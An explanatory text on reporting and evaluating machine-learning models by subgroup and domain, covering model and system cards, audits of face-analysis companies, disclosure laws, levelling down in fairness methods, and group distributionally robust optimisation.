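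Given these studies, skin tone alone is unlikely to explain most of the errors, but the studies differ on how much hair, make-up and facial structure contribute. Whatever the cause, the errors still affect the same people, such as a darker-skinned woman whom the software mislabels because of her short hair.

### What to check when one domain is weak

An evaluator who finds a low score at one hospital should first rule out problems that would make any further analysis pointless. A sensible order is:

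1. Confirm the gap on fresh data, with an interval that allows for the number of hospitals compared.
2. Check for labelling errors, both at the weak hospital and at one where the model does well.
3. Find out how the cases entered the test set. If the hospital sent only X-rays that had puzzled its doctors, the score says little about its ordinary patients. A consecutive series of patients would be better.
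4. Compare the case mix. Choose a few variables before looking at the adjusted scores, check that the hospitals have enough similar cases, and report the raw and matched results together.
5. Locate any gap that remains. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that first looks for subgroups with a large loss of performance and then searches for the variables behind it. An expert decides in advance how large a subgroup and a loss must be to matter.
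6. Test the suspected cause by changing one thing at a time. If the scanner is the suspect, the evaluator can process the same X-rays with another hospital's settings and run the model again.
7. Try another model on the same cases, ideally one trained on local data. This is worth doing even if the case mix explains the gap, because a better result would show that the "hard" cases are hard only for the original model.

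The right remedy depends on the answers. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, the developer may need local training data or a missing input, as in Maryland. If the model fails on unfamiliar cases, the developer can collect more of them. If no model does well, the hospital may need better tests or a doctor to review those cases.

Hospital B also needs a warning, even though its case mix fully explains its gap with A, because the model is wrong for 11% of B's patients, nearly three times the rate at A.

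## Publishing the results: model cards, outside audits and legal duties

Staff at hospital B can act on a warning only if someone publishes the figures behind it. The usual place for them is a model card, a short document that developers release with a model. Outside auditors sometimes publish what a developer has left out, and a few laws now require certain breakdowns.

### What a model card contains

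Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers release every trained model with a card of one or two pages. They pointed to the data sheets that electronics makers publish for their components, which give performance under different test conditions. Two of the nine authors, Timnit Gebru and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, also worked on the audits of face-analysis systems. The card has nine parts:

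| Part | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version it is, what type of model it is, and where to send complaints |
| Intended use | The purposes and users the developer had in mind, and similar uses for which the model is unsuitable |
| Factors | The conditions that might change the model's performance, which of them the developer tested, and why |
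| Metrics | The measures of performance, the decision threshold and the method of estimating uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | The test sets, the reasons for choosing them and any processing of the data |
| Training data | The same details or, if the data are confidential, at least the mix of groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors, with error bars |
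| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks to people's health or safety, and steps to reduce harm |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the test data, and further tests that someone should run |

Reporting by domain was part of this design. Mitchell and colleagues divide the factors into instruments, environments and groups of people. A camera's lens and software are instruments, while lighting and humidity belong to the environment. They ask for results by demographic group, by "domain-relevant conditions", and by combinations of the two. A card for a face detector could therefore have a row for older women in poor light, and a card for an X-ray model could have a row for patients over eighty on a portable scanner.

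In the section on factors, the developer lists every factor that could plausibly matter, then separately lists the factors that the results cover, and explains any difference. A developer who knows that scanners matter but has tested only one model of scanner would have to disclose that. This is the card's best protection against selective reporting, because a table of results alone doesn't show which rows the developer left out.

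Mitchell and colleagues also recommend testing on both typical and difficult cases. For a model that a company will use in a workplace where most people are alike, they suggest one test set that matches the staff and another with people the model may perform worse on, such as children, the elderly and outsiders. For online model cards, they suggest a slider that shows how the results change with the decision threshold. A slider would have been useful for the British police's search tool, which performed worst on Black women at one threshold and on Black men at another.

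### The card for a smile detector

One of the two worked examples is a card for a model that decides whether a person in a photograph is smiling. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto trained and tested it on CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs. They intended it for uses such as finding photographs of people smiling in an album or describing pictures to blind people. The card warns against using it to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs judged only whether a face appeared to be smiling.

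The card lists gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as relevant factors, but reports results only for gender and age because the data had no labels for the rest. The first example of a model card therefore had no results by domain, although "Model Cards for Model Reporting" asks for them a few pages earlier. Readers can still see the omission, and the card's caveats recommend a better test set with labels for skin type, camera and environment.

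The card gives four error rates, with 95% intervals, for men and women, for younger and older people, and for each combination of the two. Across the whole test set, all four rates are between 4% and 14%. Men as a whole have a higher false negative rate, meaning the model misses their smiles more often. Older men have a much higher false discovery rate, the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest training the model further with more pictures of older men.

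The false discovery rate also depends on the case mix. Suppose a model detects 90% of smiles and labels 10% of unsmiling faces as smiling. If half the people in a group are smiling, 10% of its "smiling" labels will be wrong. If only 30% are smiling, about 21% will be wrong, even though the model's error rates on smiling and unsmiling faces are the same as before. To interpret the result for older men, a reader would need to know what share of them were smiling.

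The other worked example covers two versions of a tool that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the later one treated identity terms much more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers need to update the card with every release.

### How developers fill in their cards

Model card templates still ask for results broken down by group or condition. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) has a heading for results by single factor and another for combinations of factors, such as a demographic group within one location. But developers don't have to fill these sections in. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness testing for generative models, describes subgroup results as "recommended" in model cards and proposes "Fairness Cards" that would require them.

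Many developers leave most of the card blank. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) studied the 500 most downloaded models for classifying a text's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. Four annotators checked each card against the 39 items in Hugging Face's template, which include the factors used in the evaluation. About 74% of the cards had no information about evaluation, and 96% had nothing under bias, risks and limitations. At most about a quarter of the cards could therefore have included results broken down by group or domain.

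That count gives a rarely used model the same weight as a popular one. Among the 1,207 sentiment models that Kadasi and colleagues found, the top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads, and models with fuller cards tended to have more downloads. The typical download may therefore come with a better card than the typical model has. These figures don't show whether good cards attract users or popularity gives developers a reason to write them.

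Kadasi and colleagues also report that about 88% of developers "overstated" their models' performance, but their evidence doesn't support that word. Few cards identified the test data, so the researchers compared each published score with the model's score on standard datasets that the developer may never have used. A lower score on those datasets doesn't make the published score false. One popular model that they cite for poor results is a German-language model, which they tested on English tweets.

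The comparison is better evidence that a single score is a poor guide to other domains. The models' average F1 score was 0.41 on 1,000 new comments from Reddit forums about ten Asian countries, compared with an average of 0.74 on their cards. (F1 combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its labels that are right, and 1 is perfect.) Part of the drop may come from the labels, since the human annotators agreed only moderately. Even so, someone planning to analyse Reddit comments would have learned more from a separate score for informal political text than from the published average.

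Other researchers are trying to collect published results in one place. By June 2026 the database behind *Evaluation Cards* (2026) held 101,955 results for 5,816 models, or about 18 per model. *Evaluation Cards* reports that English-language benchmarks and the largest models are over-represented because the database's sources have the same bias. Pooling published results also can't provide a result for a domain that no developer measured.

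### What AI laboratories report by language and field

Leading AI laboratories publish much longer documents, usually called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has 212 pages. Anthropic published it on September 1 and released the model's next version ten weeks later, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

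The September card gives detailed results by subject but only averages by language. Fable 5.1 scored 94.0% on a test of general knowledge in 42 languages, from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and 93.0% on a test in English and ten Indian languages. Anthropic notes in the card that output quality varies by language, but these averages don't show in which languages the model does worse. If it scored 60% in one of the 42 languages and 94.8% in each of the others, the average would still be 94.0%.

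Two years earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) separately covered five languages that are rare on the internet: Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. To test the model in them, OpenAI and outside researchers translated two popular benchmarks and wrote new reading tests for three of the languages. The company reported that GPT-4o narrowed the performance gap between these languages and English.

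Anthropic's safety results show how much a breakdown by setting can add. The table gives the percentage of acceptable responses to harmful or risky requests. "API" means the bare model, as software developers use it, and "Claude.ai" means Anthropic's website, where the model also receives standing safety instructions. A dash means the card's text does not give that percentage.

| Subject | Single request, API | Single request, Claude.ai | Conversation, API | Conversation, Claude.ai |
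|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set, 16 policy areas | 94.67% | 99.53% | – | – |
| Child safety | 99.90% | 99.98% | 84% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 100% | 60% | 94% |
| Disordered eating | 95.69% | 99.43% | – | – |
| Elections | 99.67% | 100% | 90% | 88% |

The model looks almost perfect on single requests about suicide and self-harm. In longer conversations on the subject, it responded appropriately only 60% of the time on the API (±14 points), compared with 94% on the website (±7). A developer building a counselling app on the API would need the 60% figure, which a pooled safety score would hide. Anthropic grades conversations on each subject by different criteria, so the figures in the last two columns can't be compared across subjects.

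The same results give a single pooled figure of 94.67% for requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian.

Anthropic's test for social bias covers age, race, gender, disability and other attributes, but the Mythos 5.1 model card gives one bias score for all of them. The score is positive if the model's errors lean towards stereotypes and negative if they lean away. Mythos 5.1 scored −0.91% on questions with enough information to answer. Opposite leanings can cancel out, so a score near zero doesn't show that the model is unbiased on each attribute. The model's health score, 66.7% on 5,000 realistic conversations, also isn't broken down by specialty or country.

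### The re-audit of face-analysis companies

A model card's reliability depends on the people who fill it in. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that any standard format would soon prevent misleading cards, and also recommended outside audits. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) investigated whether such an audit changes what companies sell.

IBM, Microsoft and Face++ received *Gender Shades* in December 2017, in a version that did not name the companies. This gave them time to respond before the paper's publication in February 2018. Security researchers follow a similar procedure when they find a flaw in software. All three companies then released new versions of their classifiers, IBM 66 days after the private warning and Microsoft and Face++ after about 190 days.

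On August 21, 2018, Buolamwini and Raji ran the same parliamentary portraits through the new versions. They also tested classifiers from Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not covered. They chose Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to police, and Kairos, a small company, because it had responded publicly to the first audit. The table gives the gap in error rates between each classifier's best and worst group. For the first three companies, the overall error is calculated from the 2017 rate and the published reduction.

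| Company | Audited in 2017 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | – | 22.5 points | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | – | 31.4 points | 8.7% |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. No other group improved as much, although darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate at every company. IBM's rate for them roughly halved, to 17.0%. Muthukumar and colleagues found almost the same rate that month on their copy of the benchmark. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

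Like the earlier check within South Africa, these results weaken the idea that poor photographs caused the gap, because new software did much better on the same portraits.

### How much public naming explains

The comparison between named and unnamed companies is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast as the named companies from a worse start. The comparison group was also very small, with only two companies, and Buolamwini and Raji did not choose them at random. Kairos had already read and responded to the first audit, so it was not free of the audit's influence.

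The named companies' responses are better evidence. All three released updates within seven months of the warning, and the largest improvements were for the group that the audit had singled out. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. The audit therefore probably at least sped up the repairs. The study can't separate the effect of public naming from that of the private warning, because the same three companies received both.

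Naming several competitors at once may have added to the pressure, since a company that did nothing would look worse than its rivals. An audit that hides the companies' names or covers only one company loses this effect. Measuring how much naming adds would require audits of many products, with some results published and others sent only to the developer.

One disagreement shows why auditors need to publish their method along with their figures. IBM rebuilt the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the 17.0% in the re-audit. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, while Buolamwini and Raji counted every label the classifier returned. IBM's figure could be useful to a customer who discards uncertain answers, but only if it is reported with the share of women whose photographs would be discarded.

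The re-audit has a similar gap because it left out photographs in which the software found no face. If a classifier misses faces more often in one group than in others, its error rate for that group will look too low. Each row of a published table should therefore include the number of examples that produced no answer.

### Objections to audits, and the replies

Critics argue that companies repair only what auditors test. An audit of gender classification gives a company a reason to improve that task for four groups, on portraits like those in the benchmark. NIST's 2019 study found large gaps in face recognition after these repairs, so improving gender classification had not removed the gaps elsewhere in the field. IBM's copy of the test also shows that, although the auditors had not released the portraits, a company could rebuild the benchmark from its published description and, in principle,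 tune a product to it.

A practical argument for narrow audits is that a company can act more easily on a specific finding about a specific product than on a general complaint. A second, private test set with a similar mix of people would show whether the company's fix works beyond the original images. Auditors can also change the task or the groups from one audit to the next. The results for Amazon and Kairos suggest that neither measure helps with companies that nobody audits.

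The same problem would arise with domains. If an auditor reports that an X-ray model fails at Hospital 3, the developer can add Hospital 3's images to the training data and close that gap without improving the model at other hospitals. The auditor would need to keep some test hospitals secret and replace them after publishing their results.

Another objection is that companies trying to serve under-represented people better can end up using their faces without asking them. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces to help correct the imbalance in its data. It took the photographs from Flickr, where users had posted them under open licences without knowing that a company would use them for face recognition.

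Auditors can avoid some of this harm by using public figures, as *Gender Shades* did, or volunteers, as the National Physical Laboratory and Xiang and colleagues did. Getting consent costs money and limits the size of the dataset, which makes the results for small groups less certain. Hospital tables also carry a privacy risk, because a row for six patients over eighty at a named clinic might let a neighbour work out whose X-ray the model got wrong. The publisher may have to merge that row with another and disclose the change.

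The most basic objection is that an accurate system can still do harm. A face-recognition tool with equal error rates across groups could help a government track all its citizens. Whether police should use such a tool is a separate question, but civil rights groups did cite *Gender Shades* in campaigns against police use. During the protests over racial equality in June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law.

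### Legal duties to report by group

New York City has one of the most specific laws on disaggregated reporting. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that plays a large part in hiring and promotion decisions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

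The city requires the audit to report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a tool is used on equal numbers of people from four groups, and selects 40% of white men, 36% of white women, 38% of Black men and 24% of Black women. The ratio is 0.77 for women and 0.82 for Black applicants, but 0.60 for Black women, a disparity that the separate ratios for sex and race understate.

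An impact ratio is based on how often a tool selects people and doesn't measure accuracy, so a tool could select every group at the same rate and still reject a far larger share of qualified applicants in one group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids publishing some very noisy figures but omits results for the smallest groups.

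The law doesn't require results by domain either. An auditor may combine data from several employers, so a tool that disadvantages women at one firm can still have a good overall ratio.

Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because an employer need not publish anything if it decides that its software plays too small a part in its decisions for the law to apply. Outsiders usually can't check that judgement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

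The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires something closer to a model card. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and medicine. Developers of these systems must keep technical documentation for regulators that gives the system's overall expected accuracy and its accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom they intend it to be used. The instructions for customers must include performance for specific groups only "when appropriate".

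The Act covers domains less directly. The instructions must describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, which would include a scanner on which the model is known to fail. Training and test data must also reflect the geographical and practical setting in which customers will use the system. Neither rule explicitly requires a separate score for each setting.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Developers should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to their products.

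In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that use AI recommends that developers report performance for subgroups of patients, such as those defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and examine whether it holds up across clinical sites and imaging equipment. The draft includes a sample model card. Of the three sets of rules, this one comes closest to reporting by domain, but FDA guidance does not bind developers.

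### A results table for domains

A table of results by domain can borrow most of its columns from these sources. It needs the number of examples, an interval for each error rate and a description of the case mix. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes the case mix in its results for a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. The paper's table covers patient characteristics and how staff took the image, and lists the share of patients in each subgroup who have the condition.

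The share of patients with the condition matters because such models typically classify healthy patients correctly more often than sick ones, so their accuracy tends to be lower where the condition is more common.

The results table should also include rows for domains without results. A later note in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of the model's alignment: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

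Here is a sample table, with invented figures, for a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. The developer trained the model at Hospitals 1 and 2, used one decision threshold everywhere and tested one X-ray per patient. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Domain | In training data? | X-rays | With pneumonia | Pneumonia cases missed | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1, fixed scanners | Yes | 2,000 | 10% | 12% (8–17%) | 5% (4–6%) |
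| Hospital 2, fixed scanners | Yes | 1,500 | 10% | 14% (9–20%) | 6% (5–7%) |
| Hospital 3, fixed scanners | No | 600 | 15% | 20% (13–29%) | 7% (5–10%) |
| Hospital 3, portable scanners | No | 200 | 35% | 43% (32–55%) | 22% (15–29%) |
| All tested X-rays | | 4,300 | 12% | 18% (15–22%) | 6% (5–7%) |
| Hospitals 1 and 2, portable scanners | No | Not tested | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Children's hospitals | No | Not tested | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

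The model has a pooled accuracy of 92.4%, but it misses about two in five pneumonia cases on Hospital 3's portable scanners. The result on that hospital's fixed scanners is less certain because the interval for missed cases overlaps those of the first two hospitals.

The table doesn't show whether the portable scanners cause the failure. Hospitals often use them for patients too ill to leave their beds, and the high share of pneumonia in that row suggests a different mix of patients. Tests on portable scanners at Hospitals 1 and 2 would help separate the effect of the scanner from that of the hospital. Until someone runs those tests, staff at Hospitals 1 and 2 know they have no evidence that the model works on their portable scanners.

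## Where fairness and robustness want different things

Suppose a regulator tells the developer of the pneumonia model to close the gap between Hospital 1, where the model misses 12% of cases, and Hospital 3's portable scanners, where it misses 43%. The developer could improve the model on portable scanners, but it would be easier to degrade it at Hospital 1 until it misses 43% of cases there too. No hospital would accept that, but a rule that requires only equal miss rates permits it. Some common methods for making models fairer also worsen performance where the model does better, though less severely.

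### Equality at someone's expense

Levelling down is philosophers' term for reducing an inequality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that it often results from the way developers enforce fairness. They imagine a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer first moves borderline Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Eventually any further false alarms become unacceptable, but a gap remains. A developer who insists on equality then moves borderline white patients to "low risk", so the model misses more of their cancers without helping any Black patient.

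Requiring equal sensitivity in two groups can lower it in one of them, even if nobody intends this. The rule doesn't set a level, so 90% for both satisfies it and so does 30%. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the rule. Changing a prediction reduces accuracy only slightly if the model was unsure about it, and both groups include such cases. Suppose sensitivity is 60% in one group and 80% in the other, and moving a group by d points reduces accuracy by d² units, because each further point involves patients about whom the model is more certain. Raising the first group to 80% would reduce accuracy by 400 units. Moving both groups to 70% would reduce it by 100 units each, or 200 in total, so developers would tend to choose that model even though it lowers sensitivity in the second group.

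Mittelstadt and colleagues tested examples from two popular fairness toolkits. They ran Fairlearn's introductory example, which predicts income from US census records, under three fairness rules. Each time, results improved for the worse-served sex and declined for the better-served one. They found the same pattern in an example from IBM's AI Fairness 360. Because these were tutorials, they don't show how often companies release levelled-down models.

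A loss for one group is levelling down only if the other group could have made the same gain without it. To test this, the researchers gave each sex its own cut-off score and required only that the rate of positive decisions stay above a minimum for both. Women's rate then rose to match men's while men's stayed the same, which the researchers call levelling up. This reduced overall accuracy more than the usual method did, but they plotted the results on the training data, so it is uncertain how much accuracy would fall on new people.

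Fairness methods applied to deep networks can do worse than level down, reducing accuracy for every group. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested a range of published methods on networks trained to recognise attributes in CelebA's celebrity photographs. Averaged over 13 attributes, every existing method tested made the network less accurate for both men and women. The better-served sex lost more accuracy, so the gap narrowed, and someone who looked only at the gap would have counted the method a success. Chris Russell worked on both this paper and the one on levelling down, so the two are not independent.

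Their explanation is that a large network makes hardly any errors on its training photographs for either sex, so a penalty for unequal errors in training has almost nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new photographs. A method that disrupts training can still narrow the gap, because a network that guesses at random is equally inaccurate for both sexes.

Zietlow and colleagues added synthetic photographs that blended similar faces. With 10,000 training photographs, this raised accuracy for the worse-served sex from 85.7% to 85.9%, and overall accuracy rose too. However, the gap in true positive rates, a standard measure of unfairness, widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. The gain in accuracy is tiny, but a developer who relied on the gap to choose an approach would have rejected the only one in the comparison that helped the worse-served sex.

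Some people defend levelling down when resources are scarce. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of US colleges that spend heavily on prestigious men's sports and can't afford to spend as much on women's, so cutting the men's budget may be the only way to equality. Levelling down can also be a protest. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry, and a developer could similarly hold back a model until it works for everyone. These arguments don't fit cancer detection well, since finding one patient's tumour takes nothing from another. They fit better if a clinic can scan only a fixed number of people, because extra scans for one group then mean fewer for the rest.

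Robustness has the same problem. If it means maintaining performance when circumstances vary, as in the definition NIST uses, a model with 70% accuracy everywhere is more robust than one with 95% in its training domain and 88% elsewhere. Robustness researchers mostly avoid this absurd result because benchmarks such as WILDS score models by their accuracy on the new data, not by the drop in accuracy.

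### Judging a model by its worst-off group

Fairness does not have to mean equality, however. It can mean doing as well as possible for whichever group does worst, a standard that Zietlow and colleagues recommend and that philosophers associate with John Rawls. In machine learning it is called min-max fairness. The developer looks for the classifier f that achieves

min over f of max over groups g of P(f is wrong | g),

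the smallest possible value of the highest error rate in any group. Levelling down gains nothing here, because extra errors in a well-served group cannot reduce the errors in the worst-served one. In the earlier comparison of systems A and B, this standard prefers A despite its larger gap.

Robustness researchers reached the same formula by another route. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, wanted models that would survive a change in the proportions of known groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), assumes that future data could contain the groups in any proportions q₁, …, qₖ, and prepares for the worst of them:

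min over models of max over q of (q₁·L₁ + … + qₖ·Lₖ),

where Lᵢ is the average loss in group i. A weighted average can't be larger than its largest part, so the worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. Preparing for any mix of groups is therefore the same task as serving the worst-off group as well as possible. During training, the method keeps shifting weight towards groups with high losses.

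The researchers tested group DRO on three tasks in which a shortcut works for most examples but fails for a few. In one task, waterbirds usually appear in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show them on land. The table compares ordinary training with group DRO stopped early.

| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
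|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | Sex | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Whether two sentences agree | Words such as "never" | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 12 to 47 points, while average accuracy fell by one to four points. Early stopping mattered as much as the new objective, group DRO. When Sagawa and colleagues let the networks train to completion with standard settings, group DRO did no better than ordinary training on hair colour and hardly better on sentences. The networks had again fitted their training data almost perfectly, which left almost no loss to reduce in any group. Stopping early, or penalising large weights in the image networks, prevented this.

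Group DRO also has drawbacks. It needs a group label for every training example, although not for new cases, and it can sacrifice a lot of accuracy in other groups for one that no model can serve well. If one hospital's X-rays are so blurred that no model can exceed 65% accuracy on them, group DRO would give up ten points of accuracy at every other hospital to gain a tenth of a point there, as long as the others stayed above 65%. Setting a minimum standard for each group, as levelling up does, avoids this problem if the minimum is achievable.

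Some complaints that count under an equality standard don't count under the worst-off (min-max) standard. Suppose a hiring tool judges men's applications correctly 99% of the time and women's 85% of the time, and no available method can do better for women. The tool meets the worst-off standard. But women and men compete for the same jobs, so strong female candidates lose out partly because the tool identifies strong male candidates more reliably. Patients having X-rays read aren't competing in this way, so a patient in a group whose X-rays the model reads correctly 85% of the time is not worse off because the model is more accurate for another group.

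Five years later, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared group DRO with five other ways of training chest X-ray models. On new patients from the training hospital, group DRO narrowed gaps between age groups with little loss of overall performance. At other hospitals, a different method left the smallest gaps on average.

### The groups in the table or the next hospital

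Fairness auditors usually want to know how a model performs on the groups they tested, whereas robustness researchers often want to predict how it will perform at a hospital they haven't tested. The average over the tested hospitals makes that prediction look much more certain than it is.

Suppose evaluators test a model at ten hospitals, and its accuracy averages 88%, with a standard deviation s of 5 points between hospitals. For the average over all hospitals of this kind, the 95% interval is

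88 ± 2.26·s/√10, or about ±3.6 points.

(The figure 2.26 replaces the usual 1.96 because ten hospitals give only a rough estimate of s.) For the score at one new hospital, it is

88 ± 2.26·s·√(1 + 1/10), or about ±12 points.

The average is therefore probably between 84% and 92%, but the next hospital could score anywhere from 76% to 100%. A buyer who used the first interval to predict the score at one hospital would be far too confident. Testing 100 hospitals would narrow the interval for the average to about ±1 point, but the interval for the next hospital only to about ±10, because hospitals would still differ from one another as much as before.

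Part of the spread between hospitals is due to chance. If each supplied 200 X-rays, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, which leaves about 4.4 points for real differences. The interval for the new hospital's true accuracy, as opposed to its score on another 200 X-rays, is about ±11 points.

The calculation assumes that hospital accuracies follow a bell curve, which is doubtful so close to 100%. A cruder forecast assumes only that the new hospital comes from the same pool as the other ten, which gives it one chance in eleven of scoring below all of them. Both forecasts fail if the ten were unusual, as hospitals that share data with developers may well be.

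The two fields differ less than this suggests. A robustness evaluator should still report each hospital separately, because patients at the worst one have a claim to know about it whatever happens elsewhere. Fairness evaluators also need forecasts when a product moves to a new country or hospital, and they can use the same formula with the gap between groups in place of accuracy. If women's accuracy is on average 2 points below men's at ten hospitals, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the gap at the next hospital could be anything from 11 points against women to 7 points in their favour.

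### What a developer may do with a label

A developer can feed a hospital's name into a model, set a separate decision threshold for that hospital or train a separate model on its data, and hardly anyone would object. Doing the same with race or sex may be illegal. As Mittelstadt and colleagues explain, laws against direct discrimination forbid treating people less favourably on such grounds. Their method of levelling up sets separate cut-off scores for women and men, so it needs to know each person's sex. In US hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests according to race or sex, so an employer there could not simply adopt that method.

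In medicine, whether a model should use attributes such as sex or race depends more on the disease. Yang and colleagues point out that sex directly affects the risk of breast cancer, so a model that ignored it would be worse for patients. Race more often stands in for something else, such as income or access to care, and its link with disease can vary between places. Yang and colleagues leave the people who deploy the model to decide whether to use such a stand-in.

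Removing the label from the inputs doesn't solve the problem either, because a model can often infer it. Yang and colleagues took networks trained only to detect disease, froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer to predict the patient's age, race or sex. The frozen layers' features held enough information to make these predictions. Among models that judged whether an X-ray was free of disease, those whose features revealed more about age also had larger gaps between old and young patients, with a correlation of 0.82. This doesn't prove that the models used age as a shortcut, but it gives a developer reason to check. In a study of pneumonia detection, Zech and colleagues found that X-rays also carry information about the hospital they came from.

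The limits on using hospital names are practical rather than legal. A model that relies on the hospital's name has no information to use at a new hospital. Separate thresholds or models for each hospital also need labelled local data and regular maintenance.

Fairness and robustness differ most over the simplest remedy, which is not to use the model where it fails. If an X-ray model does badly at one hospital, the developer can leave that hospital out, and its doctors will read X-rays as they did before. But excluding darker-skinned women from a phone's face unlock because it does badly for them makes the unfairness worse, since they then can't use the feature at all.

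Withdrawing a model from one hospital can affect one group of patients much more than others. Suppose Hospital 3 has 100 patients, 60 of them Black, and the other two hospitals have 900 patients, 90 of them Black. Withdrawing the model from Hospital 3 then takes it away from 40% of all Black patients and fewer than 5% of everyone else. But excluding a group can be right. If a model is unreliable for patients over 80 and doctors read their X-rays more accurately, not using it for them protects them. In both cases, the decision should depend on whether the excluded patients get an alternative at least as good as the model.

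### Methods that crossed between the fields

Race and religion often go unrecorded, so fairness researchers developed ways to protect groups that nobody has labelled. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, adapted the idea for robustness. They also showed how many methods the two fields had invented in parallel:

| What the method tries to do | Version for domains | Version for groups of people |
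|---|---|---|
| Equalise the average loss | Risk extrapolation | CVaR fairness |
| Minimise the worst loss when the groups are unknown | Distributionally robust optimisation | Fairness without demographics |
| Make the model's internal features imply the same outcome everywhere | Invariant risk minimisation | Group sufficiency |
| Equalise predictions among cases with the same correct answer | Conditional adversarial training | Equalised odds |

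Some methods in their comparison have no listed counterpart. For example, multicalibration, which makes a model's risk estimates accurate within each of many groups, appears only on the fairness side.

The method that Creager and colleagues built has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, which will probably learn some shortcuts.
2. Divide the training examples into two artificial domains, choosing the split that makes the relation between the classifier's features and the correct answer differ as much as possible. If the classifier relies on backgrounds, birds in their usual setting tend to end up in one domain and birds in the wrong setting in the other.
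3. Train a new model that has to do well in both domains, for example with group DRO.

On the bird photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7% and lowered average accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Group DRO with the true labels reached 84.6%. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for group DRO with labels.

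The method still needed some labels, since the researchers tuned the settings for the comments using worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. It also depends on the first classifier relying on the misleading feature. In a test with coloured digits, the method failed when shape predicted the answer better than colour did in training. The first classifier had then learned shape, which was the right feature, and splitting the data by that classifier's behaviour taught the new model to avoid it.

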